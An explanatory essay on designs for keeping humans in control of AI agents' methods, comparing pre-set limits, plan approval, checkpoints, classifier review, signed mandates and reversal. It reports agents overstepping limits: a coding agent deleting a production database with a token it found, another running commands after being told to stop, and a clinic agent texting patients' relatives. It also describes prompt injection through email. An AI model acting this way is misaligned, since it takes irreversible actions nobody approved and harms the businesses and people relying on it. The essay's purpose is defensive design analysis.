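The receptionist who approves several hundred proposals a day has very little say over the AI agent's methods. The dental chain could instead have restricted what the agent could reach, asked it for a plan, made it stop before certain acts or arranged to undo them afterwards. These designs return different choices to people. Fixed limits, set before the agent starts work, return most of the choices that mattered at the clinics, and they are fairly cheap. Approving acts one by one, which is what most people mean by a "human in the loop", has the worst record.

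### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane describes what happened on 24 April 2026 to his company, PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations and payments. Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data.

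The AI agent needed an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. The agent sent Railway a single command, and nine seconds later the production database was gone. No step required a person to confirm the command. The backups seemed to be gone too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings.

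Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company has since recovered the data. Nobody at PocketOS had asked for a deletion. The AI agent had chosen the method, the tool and the credential by itself.

The AI agent also had written safety rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, it produced a "confession" that listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, but it does quote a rule that banned "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. Crane thinks the agent ignored the rule, but it seems at least as likely that the rule's author hadn't thought of storage volumes.

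### Limits set before the run

The simplest design is to decide in advance which data the AI agent can open, which tools it can use, whom it can contact and how much it can spend. In an example from the ICO, a person authorises an AI agent to make purchases automatically up to a certain amount, and it has to ask permission to go higher. Someone who sets a limit of £200 hasn't chosen any particular purchase, but she has decided how bad the worst one can be. (She should limit the total as well, or the AI agent could make fifty purchases at £190.)

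Singapore's guidance for companies, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), separates an AI agent's "action-space", meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, meaning how freely it decides what to do. A deployer can reduce one without the other. The receptionist's queue reduces autonomy but leaves the action-space unchanged. Limits on tools and permissions reduce the action-space but still let the agent improvise with what it has.

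IMDA advises companies to build limits into the system and not rely on instructions in a prompt, which an AI agent may bypass or "forget." If an agent shouldn't use a tool, the company should block the tool. Crane came to the same conclusion after a bad experience, stating that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

At the clinics, the manager could have decided most of the essential means herself by giving the AI agent no browser, letting it open only the booking records, and restricting the messaging account to patients' own numbers. If the agent had then concluded that relatives might help, it would have had to ask her to change the settings. It would have been hard for her to approve that request without thinking, because granting it would have required an unusual step.

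The main drawbacks are lost usefulness and upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which isolates an AI agent's tools from everything else, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Broad tools are a particular problem. IMDA notes that an agent with access to a computer and browser can do whatever a person could do with them, so blocking a few named tools achieves little if the agent can still use the browser.

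Limits also fail when the deployer is wrong about what they allow. PocketOS thought it had a token for managing domains. Crane complains that all of Railway's tokens had sweeping powers, whatever their purpose. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, restricted to one workspace or project, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Both may be right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes for automated scripts restrict *where* a program can act, while Crane wanted one that restricted what it could do there.

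### The rule of 2

The AEPD recommends a minimum rule for combining permissions, which it calls the "rule of 2". It dates the rule to 2021, when it applied to the security of web browsers, and says several authors have since adapted it to AI agents. The rule concerns three properties:

1. The AI agent processes information from sources that nobody controls.
2. It has access to sensitive information.
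3. It acts automatically, without human supervision.

An AI agent may have at most two of three properties: it accepts input from anyone, it can access private data, and it acts by itself. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) gives the example of an agent that answers email. Anyone can write to it, it can open the user's private files, and it sends replies by itself, so a stranger could send it a message with hidden instructions to reply with the files.

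Removing any one of the three properties blocks that attack. If the AI agent must read strangers' messages and open private files, a person has to supervise what it does as a result. If it must open private files and act alone, it may use only information whose integrity and security somebody has guaranteed. If it must read strangers' messages and act alone, it can't have access to private files.

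The clinics' AI agent had all three properties, since it read social media, held the patient list and sent texts unsupervised. Removing its browser would not have been enough, because patients' replies also come from outside. To follow the rule, the chain would have had to check outgoing messages or let the AI agent send reminders without reading the replies.

The AEPD presents the rule as a starting point that focuses on cybersecurity, and the rule is much better at stopping attackers than at stopping an AI agent from choosing a bad method. A clinic's AI agent that reads only the clinic's records could text a patient's sister, using the number listed in the patient's emergency contacts, without breaking the rule. PocketOS's AI agent had access to sensitive data and acted alone, but nothing in Crane's account suggests that a stranger had given it any input, so the rule would probably have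 allowed the deletion. A deployer that follows the rule still has to decide which methods are acceptable.

### Approval of a plan

The most direct way to give a person the choice of methods is to have the AI agent list them in a plan and wait for approval before starting work. IMDA suggests letting the person edit the plan, which may be more productive than only approving or rejecting it. The AEPD describes a stricter version, in which people set the main steps and AI agents work out the details of each. For example, a law firm could set the stages of a court case and leave the reasoning within each stage to the software.

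People seem to read the plans that AI agents present. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programming, reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. The two rates aren't entirely comparable, because most single actions are routine and people reject plans for many reasons, including taste. But a user who rejects a plan because she would rather do the job another way is choosing the method, which is the purpose of the design.

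The clinic manager might have seen a four-line plan: study the booking records, look online for reasons why patients stay away, message the patients, and ask relatives to help with those who don't reply. She would surely have stopped at the second or fourth line. Reading the plan takes a minute, whereas the receptionist would need most of two working weeks to check the individual choices made in one week.

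The plan has to be specific, though. "Engage patients through appropriate channels" would cover the text to the sister without telling the manager that the AI agent might send it. Plans also go out of date. A plan for PocketOS's routine job would probably not have mentioned deleting a storage volume, because the AI agent turned to that only after it hit the credential problem. Approval of a plan therefore works only if the AI agent has to ask again when it departs from the plan. Other software should detect the departure, since an AI agent fixing a problem may not classify the fix as a departure.

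### Approval before serious or irreversible acts

Many deployers let the AI agent work alone until it reaches something serious. IMDA recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

- High-stakes acts, such as editing sensitive data
- Irreversible acts, such as making a payment
- Unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the AI agent's normal work
- Anything for which the user has asked to be consulted

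The AEPD's list is almost identical but adds the example that an AI agent should ask before using login credentials from its memory for a critical task. The AEPD published that advice two months before an AI agent at PocketOS used a token it had found in a file.

Dayos, an automation company described by IMDA, sorted its IT helpdesk requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the AI agent proposes a solution and the employee who made the request confirms it. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer has to approve the repair. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and anything that alters live systems. Sorting work this way would have kept the AI agent away from PocketOS's production database.

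Choosing the checkpoints is harder for the clinics. Both regulators list sending communications as an example of an irreversible act. Read literally, that would require a person to approve every reminder, and the receptionist would be back to working through her queue. It would be better to require approval only for the first message to any number that isn't a patient's own. She might see a few of those a week, and each would be unusual enough that she would stop to check it.

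Anthropic's figures for Claude Code show that the rarity of permission requests matters a great deal. Users approve 97% of the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

Most of those approvals were probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. A research company recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

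Anthropic was arguing for an automated alternative. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Crane did, and people protecting their own data would probably do better. But the testers had as little at stake at the start of a session as at the end, so this doesn't explain the decline.

IMDA suggests that approval requests be short and state the risk, and that reviewers could be required to write down their reasons for dangerous acts. It also suggests that the company track how often reviewers overrule the AI agent and how quickly they answer, since few refusals and fast replies may both mean that they have stopped reading the requests. Tencent's coding tool, another of IMDA's cases, explains complex commands in plain language before asking for approval. It also lets a user approve some commands permanently for a project, which saves clicks but means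 that one decision can cover hundreds of later uses. To limit that risk, the tool asks again if a later command looks suspicious.

IMDA would have the system refuse by default if nobody is available to answer. In the Singapore hypothetical, Alice's AI agent hacked a website while she was asleep and unable to answer. Under IMDA's default, the agent would not have hacked the website, and Alice would have missed her class.

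The AI agent also must not be able to approve its own request. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an AI agent cannot complete automatically, and suggests a text message, an email or typing the name of the volume. Typing the name is a poor choice, because an AI agent can easily do that itself.

### When software approves the software

Anthropic responded to reviewer fatigue by automating most reviews. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In this mode, a separate program, a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session,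 the system goes back to asking a person to approve actions.

In the experiment with the testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers had approved 800 of those 937. They refused only six commands that the classifier missed, so adding their refusals would have raised the total blocked to 943, about half a percentage point more.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

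The ICO expects that organisations with many AI agents may need other AI agents to supervise them, and IMDA and the AEPD both list this among their suggested measures. Anthropic's results support AI supervision as a way to prevent damage, but it is much less clear whether a human still chooses the methods when another AI supervises the agent.

A user who turns on auto mode adopts a policy about which kinds of action are acceptable, and the classifier applies that policy to each case. Anthropic wrote most of the policy, so the supplier makes part of the choice. Customers can add their own rules, including absolute bans, and those rules are human decisions. If the clinic manager had written "never contact anyone but the patient", she would have decided about the sister even though software enforced the decision. Without such a rule, the classifier would have had to infer whether contacting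 the sister was acceptable. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that auto mode may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous, and the instruction "reduce missed appointments" is very ambiguous.

A check by software does not count as human involvement under the British test for automated decisions. It would be sensible to have software do the routine checks and a person set the rules and handle the unusual cases. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

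### Signed mandates

A signed mandate is a digital record of what an AI agent may do. A person signs it before the agent starts, and other software checks each of the agent's actions against it.

In one of IMDA's cases, the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 uses an AI agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the rates for compulsory contributions, the rules for expenses and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action, blocks anything outside those terms and keeps a record that nobody can alter without detection. The agent sees only reference numbers, never salaries or bank details.

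The director has chosen almost everything important, and her signature proves it. The signature would also help an outsider who needs to know whether a payment had real authority behind it. The design suits payroll because the task is the same every month and its limits are mostly numbers. For missed appointments, the manager would have to describe acceptable methods in words, and a signed mandate to "contact patients as appropriate" is no better than none.

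A valid credential doesn't necessarily show that a human approved an AI agent's action. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that an AI agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority under which it acted. At PocketOS, Railway's system carried out a deletion because the token was genuine, although no human had agreed to the deletion. Blycha and colleagues propose registering AI agents and tying each one to an identified legal person. That would help most when AI agents from several companies deal with one another, and less in a case like PocketOS, where everybody knew whose AI agent it was.

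### Logs, reversal and stopping

In the designs described so far, a person chooses the method before the AI agent acts. Other designs let the agent act first and give people a chance to notice, stop or undo what it does.

Experienced users seem to move towards this approach. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often when something looked wrong. Monitoring can be a better use of attention than approving each step if there is enough time to react, but at PocketOS there were nine seconds.

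A stop command also has to cut off the AI agent's access, because telling it to stop may not work. Crane mentions a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", but the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. A Cursor employee later acknowledged a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to keep the agent from acting until a person approved its plan.

Delaying a deletion gives a person time to reverse it. Abdelwahab's general advice is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Before April, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Deletions made through the company's programming interface, which software uses and which the AI agent used, took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

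A delay like this gives a human back one useful choice, whether to let the method stand. It takes up storage and somewhat inconveniences anyone who wants the data gone. But a text can't be taken back once the sister has read it, and asking her to forget it would probably make things worse.

Logs can't prevent the actions they record, but they can help people decide what limits to set next. At Dayos, a reviewer audits a sample of the AI agent's routine work, including its stated reasoning, and can correct mistakes because every action in that category is reversible. If someone had been assigned to read the clinics' log, they would have seen the first search of a patient's social media, perhaps days before the first text to a relative.

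### A named accountable person

British financial regulation makes senior managers responsible for parts of a firm and lets them choose their methods. The senior managers regime began in 2016, in response to the financial crisis and later scandals, and has covered almost all regulated financial firms since 2019, according to the Bank of England. A senior manager must take reasonable steps to ensure that her part of the business "is controlled effectively", according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. If she doesn't, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can take action against her personally.

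This is a fault rule, so it doesn't make her answer for everything an AI agent does in her department. It gives her a strong personal reason to insist on the other designs, since she will one day have to show what steps she took, but it doesn't return any particular choice of method to her.

The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, published in July 2026, sorts the human's role into five stages, which Grant Thornton's *Mills Review* lists as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the observer stage, the AI acts continuously within set parameters, and people monitor the results without making individual decisions.

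The Review concludes that the regime works well at the first three stages. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that no respondent argued for changing the regime's model of accountability, though financial firms were unlikely to ask for a stricter one. The doubts concern the approver and observer stages, where meaningful human control becomes hard to demonstrate, according to Aveni's *Mills Review findings*. In a passage that Reed and colleagues quote, the Review describes a potential gap in the regulator's ability "to identify a de facto responsible party".

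The Senior Managers and Certification Regime is designed to name a responsible person in advance, but she may not have controlled how the system acted. A senior manager in an observer role can show that she set limits, tested the system and watched the results, but not that she chose how it dealt with a particular customer. Whether those steps are "reasonable" depends on what the FCA expects, and the Mills Review recommends clearer guidance on this. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects the regime itself to stay as it is, with a publication on good and poor practice later in 2026. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*, meanwhile, sets out an aim to halve the regime's burden on firms while keeping individual accountability robust.

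Dental chains are outside the regime, but a chain can still name someone responsible for its AI agent. IMDA recommends linking each agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising AI agent. The choice of person matters more than the form of the arrangement. The chain should name someone with the authority to remove the agent's browser access, rather than a receptionist who could be blamed for the agent's actions but couldn't stop them.

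### The two cases, design by design

| Design | The text to the sister | The deletion at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set before the run | Yes. The AI agent would have had to ask the manager to allow other numbers | Yes, if the token had covered only domains. The command would have failed |
| Rule of 2 | Only if the chain chose human approval of texts as its way of complying | Probably not |
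| Approval of a plan | Yes, if the plan mentioned relatives | Only if the AI agent had to return when it changed the plan |
| Approval before serious acts | Yes, if the trigger was a new recipient. Doubtful if a person had to approve every text | Yes, if the request reached a person by a route the AI agent couldn't use |
| Approval by other software | Only if a person had written the rule or the software passed the case on | The same |
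| Signed mandate | Yes, if it listed permitted recipients and software enforced it | Yes, if Railway had checked the mandate as well as the token |
| Stopping | Only if someone was watching before the text went out | No. There were nine seconds |
| Reversal | No | Yes, with the 48-hour delay, though only after the command |
| Named accountable person | Not by itself | Not by itself |

*"Yes" means that the design would have put the choice of method before a human.*

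The clinic manager could have set up most of these protections herself in an afternoon. Crane could have kept the token away from the AI agent if he had known what the token allowed, but only Railway could have delayed deletions, required confirmation or offered him a token that could only manage domains. A deployer's control over method often depends on companies whose systems the AI agent uses along the way.

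Similarly, the clinics' messaging service can't recall a text, but it could hold the first message to any new number for an hour and alert the manager. That would have given her an hour to notice that the AI agent was about to text someone's sister.
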